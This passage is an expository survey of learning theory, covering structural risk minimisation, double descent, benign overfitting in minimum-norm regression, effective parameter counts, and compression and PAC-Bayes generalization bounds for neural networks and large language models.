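Vapnik's penalty did better in an early experiment on real data. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (1991), Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 600 16-by-16-pixel images of digits and tested them on another 600. Each classifier has 257 weights, including one for a constant input. They kept all the weights and varied the strength α of the weight decay. They used Σ e_j/(e_j + α), the formula for the effective number of parameters in ridge regression, as the capacity in the SRM bound.

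At the best α the capacity was about a third of the nominal 257, and the test error fell from 12.7% to 6.3%. They then blurred the images and also tried second-order classifiers, which take products of pairs of pixels as inputs. The table gives the test errors in per cent.

| Weight decay | Blurring | Linear | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Best α | None | 6.3 | 1.5 |
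| Best α | Slight | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Best α | Heavy | 4.3 | 1.3 |

Blurring made no difference without weight decay, because it is an invertible linear operation and leaves the class of linear classifiers unchanged. It only changes which directions weight decay shrinks. The second-order classifier has a reported 66,049 weights, but nearly half are duplicates because, for example, the product of pixels 3 and 8 is also counted as the product of pixels 8 and 3. Its capacity at the best settings was 196, lower than the nominal capacity of the linear classifier.

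The α that minimised the SRM bound also minimised the test error. This is encouraging evidence about where the bound has its minimum, but not about the bound's value, which was rescaled to fit on the graph. The data also can't settle how much blurring is best for the second-order classifier, because errors of 0.8% and 1.3% on 600 images are only five and eight mistakes.

### Estimating the VC dimension from data

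Guyon and colleagues also measured the capacity directly, using a method of Vapnik, Levin and Le Cun. The method computes the maximal discrepancy between two halves of the training data, then finds the VC dimension at which the theory predicts a discrepancy of that size. The measurements agreed well with the formula.

Mpoudeu and Clarke (2019), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, adapted the idea to regression. For each of several sample sizes n_l, they draw 2n_l observations with replacement, split them into halves, fit the model to each half and compare the two sets of errors on the opposite halves. After averaging over many repetitions, they fit the curve

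c √((d/n_l) log(2en_l/d))

to the differences, adjusting both c and d. The fitted d is the estimate for that model. Among linear models with q predictors, they select the q closest to its own estimate.

They simulated data with 15 to 70 true predictors. In a typical run with 70 predictors and 700 observations, the estimate for the correct model was about 61. It was about 70 with 2,000 observations and better-chosen values of n_l. They report that AIC, BIC and cross-validation scores barely changed as models grew beyond the true size, while their estimate rose visibly. They conclude that their method gives a clearer answer.

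I find this less persuasive than they do. A nearly flat curve still has a lowest point, and with 700 observations BIC would prefer a model with one useless extra predictor only about 1% of the time. A typical true coefficient in the simulation is also more than 600 standard errors from zero, so hardly any method would leave it out. The estimated quantity isn't really the VC dimension either, because a linear class with q predictors has the same VC dimension whatever the data are, while the estimate changes when the model omits a relevant predictor. The estimate works more like a check on whether the model is correct. The method needs roughly 12 to 15 observations per predictor, and in small samples it is sensitive to the choice of the n_l.

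### The slope heuristic

Fitting c along with d is one way to deal with an unknown constant. Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart proposed another, the slope heuristic, for cases where theory gives the penalty's shape but not its size.

In least squares with k coefficients, n observations and noise variance σ², the expected training error falls by σ²/n with each further coefficient once the classes are rich enough for the approximation error to level off. The analyst adds a penalty of ck/n and gradually raises c from zero. While c is below σ², the total still falls as k grows, so the rule selects the largest class. When c passes σ², the total starts to rise with k, and the selected dimension drops suddenly. The value of c at this drop therefore estimates σ². Mallows's penalty is 2σ²k/n, so the analyst doubles that value to set the final penalty.

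The slope is doubled because, as in the derivation of C_p, the fall in training error is only half of the gap the penalty has to cover. Suppose n = 100 and the training error falls in a nearly straight line from 3.2 at k = 20 to 2.0 at k = 50. The slope is 0.04 per coefficient, so σ² is about 4 and the penalty is 0.08 per coefficient.

This fixes the problem that made three versions of the VC penalty choose three different classes from the same training errors. It also sets the constant separately for each sample, whereas the intervals experiment used fixed multipliers. But the analyst still needs a penalty with the right shape. A penalty proportional to k is wrong for a search over all subsets of k predictors, and doubling it won't correct that. The sequence of classes must also extend far enough for the approximation error to level off, or the slope will reflect real improvements in fit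 as well as noise.

### What analysts do in practice

Held-out data and cross-validation are now the usual ways to choose among flexible models. They don't require a parameter count, a noise model or an unknown constant, and they test the whole fitting procedure, including any weight decay or early stopping. Even Zhou and Landsittel, whose 2026 study was about counting effective parameters, used the cross-validated likelihood to choose their network for the birth-weight data. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* calls the theoretical understanding of this kind of selection "quite low" given how widely people use it, and gives bounds in terms of the VC dimension.

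A large sample leaves plenty of data for training after some is held out. With a million examples, an analyst can hold out 10,000, losing 1% of the training data, and compare the error rates of a hundred models to within about 0.02. With 50 examples and ten held out, the estimate of a 20% error rate has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, too large to separate most candidates. Cross-validation helps, but at this sample size AICc or C_p can be the better choice, provided the model is regular and the noise roughly fits the assumptions.

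Held-out scores can also mislead when observations are dependent. Mpoudeu and Clarke analyse the winning speeds of 103 editions of the Tour de France, in which many cyclists rode in more than one year. If one of a rider's victories is in the held-out set and another is in the training set, a model can score well by capturing that rider's form rather than a general trend. Mpoudeu and Clarke judged this dependence small enough to ignore. When it is too large to ignore, the analyst should hold out whole groups or whole periods.

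Reuse of held-out data is harder to notice. The bound at the start of this section requires a list of hypotheses fixed before anyone sees the held-out results. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so that every rule has a risk of ½, and there are 1,000 held-out examples. The best of 100 random rules will have a held-out error of about 46%, which is within the bound. But an analyst who sees all the scores can build a rule that was not on the list, by reversing every rule whose held-out error is above ½ and taking a majority vote of all 100. This vote has a held-out error of about 40%, though its risk is still ½.

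The standard protection is to keep a second held-out set unused until the choice is final. Guyon and colleagues point to another option, choosing α with the penalty and using the test set only to measure the result.

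## Why can a model with more parameters than data points predict well?

Model selection by held-out error often picks neural networks that have many more parameters than training examples and fit every training label. Most of the penalties described so far would rule these networks out because their capacity is so large compared with n. The best-understood explanation of why they can still predict well comes from linear regression. When many hypotheses fit the data exactly, the fitting procedure picks one. With enough parameters, that hypothesis can spread the noise over so many unimportant directions that the noise hardly affects predictions. Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to deep networks and whether it calls for a new theory.

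### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives percentage accuracies for training without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

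| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

All four networks have similar parameter counts and also fitted the true training labels perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranges from 51% to 86%.

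Inception's training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by 14 points with true labels and by 90 points with random ones. A worst-case bound on this gap that depends only on the class, the images and n must hold in both cases, so it can't be smaller than 90 points and is useless for the true labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits random labels, so it is close to its maximum here, and VC bounds fail for the same reason. Counting only the hypotheses that training can reach (the effective capacity) doesn't help, because training reached hypotheses that fit random labels.

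Explicit regularisation does not explain the good predictions either. Inception reached 85.8% test accuracy on true labels without weight decay or random cropping of the training images. Weight decay raised this to 86.0% and random cropping raised it to 89.3%, both small gains by comparison.

Fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few parameters. Zhang and colleagues show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with 2n + N parameters, where N is the number of coordinates of each input. We first project the inputs onto a direction that gives them different values z_1 < z_2 < … < z_n. Hidden unit j outputs max(0, z − b_j), where b_1 is below z_1 and each later b_j is between z_{j−1} and z_j. Unit j is zero on the first j − 1 inputs and positive on input j, so we can set the output weights in order, each fitting one label without changing the network's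 output on earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

These results do not rule out bounds that depend on properties of the fitted hypothesis, such as its margin, the size of its weights or its compressed size.

### The interpolation peak

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens as a model grows large enough to fit its data exactly, whereas the random-label experiments compare networks that all fit their data. They predicted the labels of 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with a weighted sum of random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen directions and frequencies. Only the weights were fitted to the data. With more than 10,000 features, many sets of weights fit the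 data exactly, and the researchers chose the set with the smallest sum of squares.

As the number of features grew, the test error fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the fit first became exact and the classifier did no better than guessing. Beyond this interpolation threshold, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent. The weights also shrank past the threshold. In a smaller example with ten data points, the scaled norm of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the curve through the points was visibly smoother with 4,000.

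They found a similar peak in a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The network has ten outputs, so it needs roughly 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, to fit all the training data.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in deep networks, both as network size grew and as a network of fixed size was trained for longer. To cover both cases, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error close to zero. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that this measure depends on the training process and the data as well as the architecture. Their hypothesis, set out in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), is that raising the effective complexity lowers the test error when it is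 well below or well above n, but can raise the error when the two are close. This also explains how more data can hurt, since a network that is past the peak for one sample size may be at the peak for a larger one.

The hypothesis predicts where the peak will be, but it doesn't define what counts as close to n or explain why the error falls past the peak. Allerbo and Schön also point out that the measure is often impossible to calculate for very large networks, because one would have to keep enlarging the training set until the network failed to fit it.

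### Least squares with more features than observations

Linear regression shows the mechanism in full. Let X be the n × p matrix of features, with p > n and linearly independent rows. Infinitely many coefficient vectors θ satisfy Xθ = y, and the one with the smallest norm is

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The solution θ̂ is a weighted sum of the n rows of X. Any other exact fit equals θ̂ plus a vector u with Xu = 0. Because u is perpendicular to every row, adding it makes the coefficient vector longer without changing the fitted values. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to θ̂ without an explicit penalty, because each step adds a weighted sum of rows.

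Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar prove in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that a two-step procedure gives the same predictions. The first step finds n directions that span the training inputs, without using the outcomes. The second fits one coefficient for each direction by ordinary least squares. Past the threshold, adding a feature changes the directions, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. It also can't increase the norm of θ̂, because the old solution, with a zero coefficient for the new feature, still fits the training data exactly.

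The peak appears even in the simplest case. Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance σ². The expected error that comes from fitting the noise is σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. For n = 100 this gives:

| p | Error from noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
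| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When p is close to n, the training inputs barely vary in some direction. Fitting the noise exactly in that direction takes a huge coefficient, so the model predicts very badly on new inputs that vary normally in that direction. When p is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and small coefficients can fit the noise.

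But the low figure at p = 1,000 is misleading on its own, because the fit covers only 100 of the 1,000 directions. On average, it misses a share 1 − n/p, here 90%, of the squared length of the true coefficient vector. If every direction is equally important, an exact fit is either very noisy or misses much of the signal.

### When fitting the noise does no harm

Interpolation works better when a few directions carry most of the variation in the inputs. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm fit is nearly as good as the best linear rule despite fitting all the noise. Let v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the inputs, which are the variances along its principal directions. After setting aside the first j directions, they measure the effective number that remain in two ways:

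r_j = Σ v_i / v_{j+1},  R_j = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²,

with the sums over i > j. Both equal the number of remaining directions if those all have the same variance, and both are smaller if the variances are unequal.

Let j* be the smallest j for which r_j is at least a certain constant times n. If j* is small enough compared with n, the excess risk due to noise is, up to constant factors,

σ²(j*/n + n/R_{j*}).

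If j* is not small compared with n, the noise adds at least a constant fraction of σ² to the risk. So overfitting is benign only if there are few important directions compared with n and a great many unimportant ones, none of which dominates the rest. Recovering the signal also requires the total variance divided by v_1 to be small compared with n.

For example, take n = 1,000, ten strong features with variance 1 and 100,000 weak features with variance 0.0001. The weak parts of the training inputs each have a squared length of about 10 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The minimum-norm fit therefore shrinks the coefficients of the strong features by about 1%, much as ridge regression with α = 10 would. The weak features make up the difference between this ridge fit and each noisy outcome. They hardly affect the prediction for a new input, because its weak part is almost perpendicular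 to those of all the training inputs. The noise adds about 0.01σ² to the risk through the strong features and another 0.01σ² through the weak ones, which are the two terms of the formula.

Bartlett and colleagues call this "self-induced regularization" in their 2021 review of deep learning theory. They describe the fitted rule as the sum of a simple component that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" component that fits the noise, and they conjecture that deep networks can be split in a similar way.

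The conditions for benign overfitting can be very narrow. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance whose eigenvalues v_i are proportional to 1/(i^a (ln(i + 1))^b), overfitting is benign only for a = 1 and b > 1. It is benign under much broader conditions when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. The proof assumes a linear rule and inputs whose principal components, after rescaling, are independent and have no heavy tails. A deep network learns its features from the data, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

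### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues argue that double descent outside deep learning does not contradict the classical picture. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and random-feature regression, again on 10,000 MNIST images. They found that each experiment added parameters first in one way and then in another, with both plotted on a single axis.

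The clearest case is the tree experiment, which begins with one tree and adds leaves until the tree can't grow any further. After that, the only way to add parameters is to add more full-grown trees and average their predictions. Test error is U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves when the number of trees is fixed, and it falls and levels off as trees are added when the number of leaves is fixed. The second descent begins where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching at 50, 100 or 200 leaves.

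The original boosting experiment added small trees in sequence until the training error was almost zero, and then averaged several independently boosted models. Here too, the test error shows no second descent when only the number of trees per model or only the number of averaged models increases.

In regression the switch is harder to see because the experiment only adds features, but it is visible in the two-step version of the minimum-norm fit. Each new feature adds a fitted coefficient until p = n, after which it only improves the directions to which the n coefficients apply. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects with principal component regression, which fits coefficients only to the directions in which the inputs vary most. When the number of features exceeded the number of fitted directions by a fixed amount, the test error was U-shaped in the number of fitted directions.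 When the number of fitted directions was held at 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000, the test error fell as features were added. Alternating between the two ways of adding parameters produced several peaks in test error, including some beyond p = n, and second descents occurred even in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

This shows that a second descent doesn't require interpolation. The threshold still matters for minimum-norm regression, because that procedure always switches at p = n, and the noise formula puts the peak there.

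### Effective parameters on unseen inputs

To put both kinds of growth on one scale, Curth and colleagues use the fact that all three methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, Σ s_i(x) y_i. Let s(x) be the list of weights for input x. If the weights don't depend on the outcomes, noise of variance σ² gives the prediction a variance of σ²‖s(x)‖². In ordinary least squares, this variance averages σ²p/n over the training inputs. They therefore define the effective number of parameters on any set of inputs I as

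(n/|I|) Σ ‖s(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the |I| inputs in the set. For ordinary least squares and the training inputs, this equals p. For an average of the q nearest points it is n/q on any inputs, the same as the classical degrees of freedom.

After interpolation, the effective parameter count differs between training and unseen inputs. In regression, once p reaches n, the minimum-norm fit predicts each training outcome by giving that outcome a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the count on the training inputs stays at n however many features there are. (A tree can fit every training label without these weights, because examples with the same label can share a leaf.) In the example with 100 observations and normal features, the expected count on new inputs is 100 times the noise error in the table. It is 102 at p = 50, rises to 10,000 at p = 102 and falls to 11 at p = 1,000.

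Classical theory could not have revealed a second descent, because it measured error on new outcomes at the training inputs. Every rule that interpolates the training data (ŷ_i = y_i for every i) has the same expected squared error on those outcomes, 2σ².

In all three experiments, the effective parameter count on unseen inputs rose up to the switch and fell after it. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count, the second descent ran back toward lower counts, and the curves looked like ordinary U-shapes. They suggest using the count to choose among models that all have zero training error, since it requires new inputs but no labels. Their evidence for this is one example with boosting.

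Allerbo and Schön object that the measure is close to a measure of test error, so plotting test error against it can't produce a double descent. This goes slightly too far, because the measure reflects only the error from noise and leaves out any signal the rule misses. But the objection shows that the folded curves are weaker evidence than they look. They trace the peak to the fit's sensitivity to noise, but they don't provide an independent measure of complexity that also predicts the error.

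The effective parameter count is also only approximate for trees and boosting. Their weights depend on the outcomes, so treating the weights as fixed leaves out the flexibility that comes from searching for a good fit, as the disputed formula for boosting did.

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the effective parameter count to them by treating each small training step as approximately linear, so predictions are again weighted sums of outcomes. On CIFAR-10, it found that larger networks did not necessarily learn more complex functions, as measured on test inputs. Grant and Wu, in *Predicting generalization with degrees of freedom in neural networks*, report that another measure modelled on degrees of freedom correlates strongly with test performance in the double-descent regime.

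### Rival measures of complexity

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) applies MacKay's formula, Σ e_j/(e_j + α), to the eigenvalues e_j of the Hessian of a trained network's loss and calls the result the network's effective dimensionality. A low value means the loss is nearly flat in most directions. Among networks with a training loss close to zero, those with a lower effective dimensionality predicted new data better, even though the calculation used only the training data.

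Curth and colleagues reply that this measure can't explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall once p exceeds n. Adding a feature can't lower any eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, so no term in the sum can fall if α is fixed. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, plots a linear example in which the effective dimensionality does fall after the threshold, presumably because of how the features or α are scaled. Wilson also concedes that flatness depends on the parameterization, since rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its Hessian without changing any prediction.

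In 2024, Patil and colleagues proposed a count that assigns a procedure the number of parameters that would give ordinary least squares the same gap between training error and error on new inputs. Allerbo and Schön compared it with the count of Curth and colleagues and found that neither rises steadily with the number of input variables in linear regression or with the degree of a polynomial. In linear regression, both peak where the number of input variables equals n. As trees are added to a random forest, Patil's count rises while that of Curth and colleagues falls.

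Allerbo and Schön's own measure, feature-similarity complexity, describes the features and not the fitted function. Let φ(x) be the list of features at input x. The complexity is

1 − E[cos² of the angle between φ(x) and φ(x′)],

where x and x′ are independent random inputs. If all inputs have parallel features, a prediction at one input fixes the predictions everywhere else up to a known factor, and the complexity is 0. If the features are nearly perpendicular, the predictions can vary almost independently and the complexity is close to 1. For the p standard normal features in the regression example it is 1 − 1/p, which rises steadily through the interpolation threshold and doesn't depend on n.

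For a neural network, the features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights. These change during training, so the complexity is averaged over the training steps, with more weight on steps that reduce the loss more.

On this scale the results are nearly the reverse of those of Curth and colleagues. Random Fourier features and random forests still show a second descent because their complexity keeps rising with size, while neural networks and boosting don't because their complexity eventually falls. A change of initialization complicates the network result of Belkin and colleagues. They started each small network from the trained weights of the next smaller one but the large networks from random weights, and on MNIST the second descent began exactly where they switched. When Allerbo and Schön used random weights throughout on CIFAR-10, test error still showed a second descent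 when plotted against the number of hidden units, but not when plotted against feature-similarity complexity.

The two groups agree about the test errors but disagree about which measure of complexity belongs on the horizontal axis. For random forests, whether double descent appears depends on whether "complexity" means what the features allow or how strongly the fitted function responds to noise. A penalty for choosing among interpolating models should use a measure closer to the second, because penalizing a measure that keeps rising while the error falls would select the wrong model.

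### Averaging over networks

If the peak comes from a single fit's sensitivity to noise, averaging many fits should reduce it. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tested this on five-layer networks of varying width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. Test loss had a clear peak near the interpolation threshold for single networks, but not for the averaged predictions of networks sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior.

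When all the labels are randomised, the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 1/10, which has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303. Every network in the experiment can express that prediction, so none of the excess loss is approximation error. At one width near the peak, single networks had a mean loss of 8.659, while the posterior average had a loss of 2.303.

However, this comparison changes two things at once, because the posterior average also uses a Gaussian prior, which acts like weight decay. Cheng and Spiegel therefore also averaged networks from ordinary training. With 20% random labels, the rise in classification error between two widths near the threshold disappeared once they averaged at least 32 networks. With all labels random, the rise in loss remained after they averaged 16. Averaging accounts for a good part of the peak, but these experiments don't show that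 it accounts for all of it.

### A soft preference or a new theory?

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation, because a very rich class with a soft preference for some hypotheses over others can avoid overfitting as well as a restricted class can. For example, a polynomial of high degree can be fitted with a penalty of γ^j w_j² on the coefficient w_j of x^j, where γ > 1. The fit then uses high powers only when they reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson compared such a polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalised one and with a quadratic, on three regression problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both at every sample size. With degree 150, it could fit pure noise exactly and still describe structured data reasonably well.

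Wilson suggests that neural networks' preference for flat, compressible solutions comes partly from their size. As parameters are added, these solutions take up a growing share of the settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to find one. In some experiments that support this, researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks could predict about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, so the preference can't come only from the training algorithm.

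SRM is a soft preference, since it allows a rich class if the fit improves enough. Wilson considers it narrower, because analysts have mostly used it to limit capacity and not to justify fitting the data perfectly. Wilson relies on bounds that penalize each hypothesis according to a weight fixed in advance, much as SRM does when every class contains a single hypothesis. In practice, the weight is calculated from the hypothesis's compressed size.

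Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, think that appeals to simple solutions leave a gap. They know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual hypothesis to good prediction. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a class, so a small class of complicated hypotheses gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. Wilson's bounds give a stronger guarantee to a hypothesis with a larger weight, but they don't fill this gap, because they hold for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complicated hypotheses.

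Noisy labels also limit what a bound of the form "training error plus penalty" can show. If the noise makes even the best rule wrong with probability q, an interpolating rule has zero training error but a risk of at least q, so the penalty in any valid bound must be at least q, however large the sample. Such a bound can show that an interpolating rule is better than guessing, but not that its risk is close to q. Wilson is right that long-standing bounds can cover networks that fit their data perfectly, but explaining benign overfitting, where an interpolating rule predicts near-optimally despite noisy data, takes a different kind of argument. Bartlett and colleagues conclude in their review that such an argument has to make stronger assumptions about how the data arise, as the theorem on minimum-norm regression does.

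### Does the peak matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is rarely a problem in practice. It tends to disappear with suitable regularisation, which most training includes in some form, and studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't show it. They value double descent mainly as a test for broader theories. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, which summarises work by Nakkiran and colleagues, likewise reports the peak in test error for networks trained without early stopping or regularisation.

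Many large models are also below the threshold at which they could fit their training data exactly. ImageNet has about a million images and a thousand classes, and Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting it exactly might take a billion parameters, more than many networks for that task had. Wilson notes that large language models often have fewer parameters than training examples.

An analyst who trains networks of increasing size without regularisation, and stops when the held-out error begins to rise, will still miss any better network beyond the peak. The analyst can avoid this by searching sizes well past the point where the training error reaches zero, or by using a tuned penalty such as weight decay, which can flatten the peak.

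## Can compressed size bound the error of a large neural network?

If a trained network compresses to a small enough file, theory guarantees a limit on its error, however many parameters it has. The guarantee is a special case of structural risk minimization (SRM), and researchers have used it to prove better-than-chance bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. These bounds are far above the errors measured on held-out data, and they apply to the compressed network rather than the original. Researchers disagree about whether the bounds explain why large networks predict well.

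### One penalty per hypothesis

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the class is countable, which covers every network that a computer can store. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a single h, Hoeffding's inequality says that the risk exceeds the training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to P(h)δ and solve for ε. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

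R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is SRM with one hypothesis in each class and P(h) as the class weight. The bound holds for all hypotheses at once, so it holds for whichever one training produces. Wilson calls P a prior, though training doesn't have to use it.

A compression program can supply the prior. If it stores h in a file of C bits, and the files form a prefix code, then P(h) = 2^(−C) is a valid choice by Kraft's inequality, and ln(1/P(h)) is C ln 2. (With ordinary files, about 2 ln C more pays for stating the file's length.)

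A network with 10⁸ parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10⁹ bits. With 10⁹ independent examples, the penalty is about 0.74, which exceeds the 0.5 error rate of random guessing between two labels. If the network compresses to 10⁶ bits, the penalty falls to about 0.02, even though the parameter count p is the same.

The bound also separates real labels from random ones, which VC and Rademacher bounds can't do for large networks. A file much shorter than n bits almost never reproduces n coin-toss labels, so a network that fits them has a penalty of at least about √(ln 2/2), or 0.59. The same architecture trained on real labels may compress much further.

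### PAC-Bayes

Many settings of a network's weights usually work about equally well, so specifying one of them exactly wastes bits. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by bounding the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) replaces ln(1/P(h)) in these bounds. If P is uniform over a million networks and Q is uniform over a thousand of them that fit well, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 10 bits, whereas naming one network takes about 20. If Q puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence is again ln(1/P(h)).

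David McAllester introduced the name PAC-Bayes and the main result in the late 1990s. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) traces the idea to description length and points out that the usual guarantee concerns the average error of networks drawn from Q. After McAllester's work, Olivier Catoni proved versions that hold for a single draw.

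Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used PAC-Bayes to get the first useful numerical bounds for networks with many more parameters than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to distinguish 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. P was a normal distribution centred on the random starting weights. Q had a separate normal distribution for each weight, centred at first on its trained value, and they adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent to minimise the bound.

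Their network with 600 hidden units has 471,000 parameters, and the best known upper bound on its VC dimension is 26 million. The divergence was only 5,144 nats, about 7,400 bits, and the bound on the error was 16.1%. The square-root formula would give about 24%, but they used a version that is tighter when training error is low. Networks drawn from Q had a test error of 3.4%. Across six networks, the largest with 2.4 million parameters, the bounds were between 16% and 22%. With random labels, from which no network can generalize, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was useless.

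Later bounds came closer to measured errors. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on the harder CIFAR-10 images. An analyst who only wants to know the error is still better off holding out data. A bound computed from Dziugaite and Roy's 10,000 test images is only about half a percentage point above the measured error.

### Bounds for language models

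A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. Its loss is the negative log of the probability it assigned to the token that follows. This loss has no upper limit, and successive tokens are not independent, so the countable-hypothesis bound doesn't apply directly.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, handled the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one observation. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V possible tokens. If the uniform part has weight a, every token has probability at least a/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/a), or about 19 bits when V = 50,000 and a = 0.1. The penalty is multiplied by the range of the loss, so a larger a reduces the penalty but makes the predictions worse.

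The model has far more parameters than there are documents, so it has to compress extremely well. It was therefore trained in compressed form from the start. Selected weight matrices could differ from their random starting values only by the product of two thin matrices, and a fixed random projection produced the entries of those thin matrices from a shorter list of numbers. A random seed reproduces the starting values and the projection, so the file needs to store little more than the short list.

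*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point. For each token, it subtracts the actual loss from the expected loss given the preceding text. These differences average zero whatever the earlier tokens were, so their sum can be bounded with Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sums. The sample size is then the number of tokens, 9 billion in one data set and 1.2 trillion in another. With so much data, storing an ordinary trained model at low precision compresses it enough for a meaningful bound.

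The table gives bounds from both papers in bits per token, along with the loss from guessing uniformly.

| Model | Parameters | Observation | Bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained compressed | 124 million | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, trained compressed | 849 million | Document | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, rounded after training | 124 million | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, rounded after training | 774 million | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
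| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 7 billion | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 70 billion | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The compression used to get the document bounds makes the model much worse. The small GPT-2 model had a validation loss of 10.53 bits when trained this way and 4.35 bits when trained normally, and the compressed version often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the normal version was 70.76 bits, far worse than the loss from guessing. The document paper reports that larger models get better bounds, but the improvement is at most 0.17 bits, and the bounds on how often the right token is missing from the model's top 100 guesses get slightly worse.

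When tokens are the observations, larger models have clearly worse bounds on the same data. At 2 bits per weight, the largest LLaMA2 model takes up about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the penalty with 1.2 trillion tokens is about 3.6 bits per token, compared with about 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Token bounds also guarantee less, because they limit only the average loss when each next token is redrawn after the same preceding text from the data set. They don't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a known context, so repeating the training text wouldn't be enough to achieve a low loss. They also found that an estimate of this average loss has a 98% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though over only four sizes of GPT-2. Their comparison with Markov chains, which predict from counts of short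 word sequences, is better evidence. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, so the GPT-2 bound of 7.6 bits reflects more than word frequencies and common pairs.

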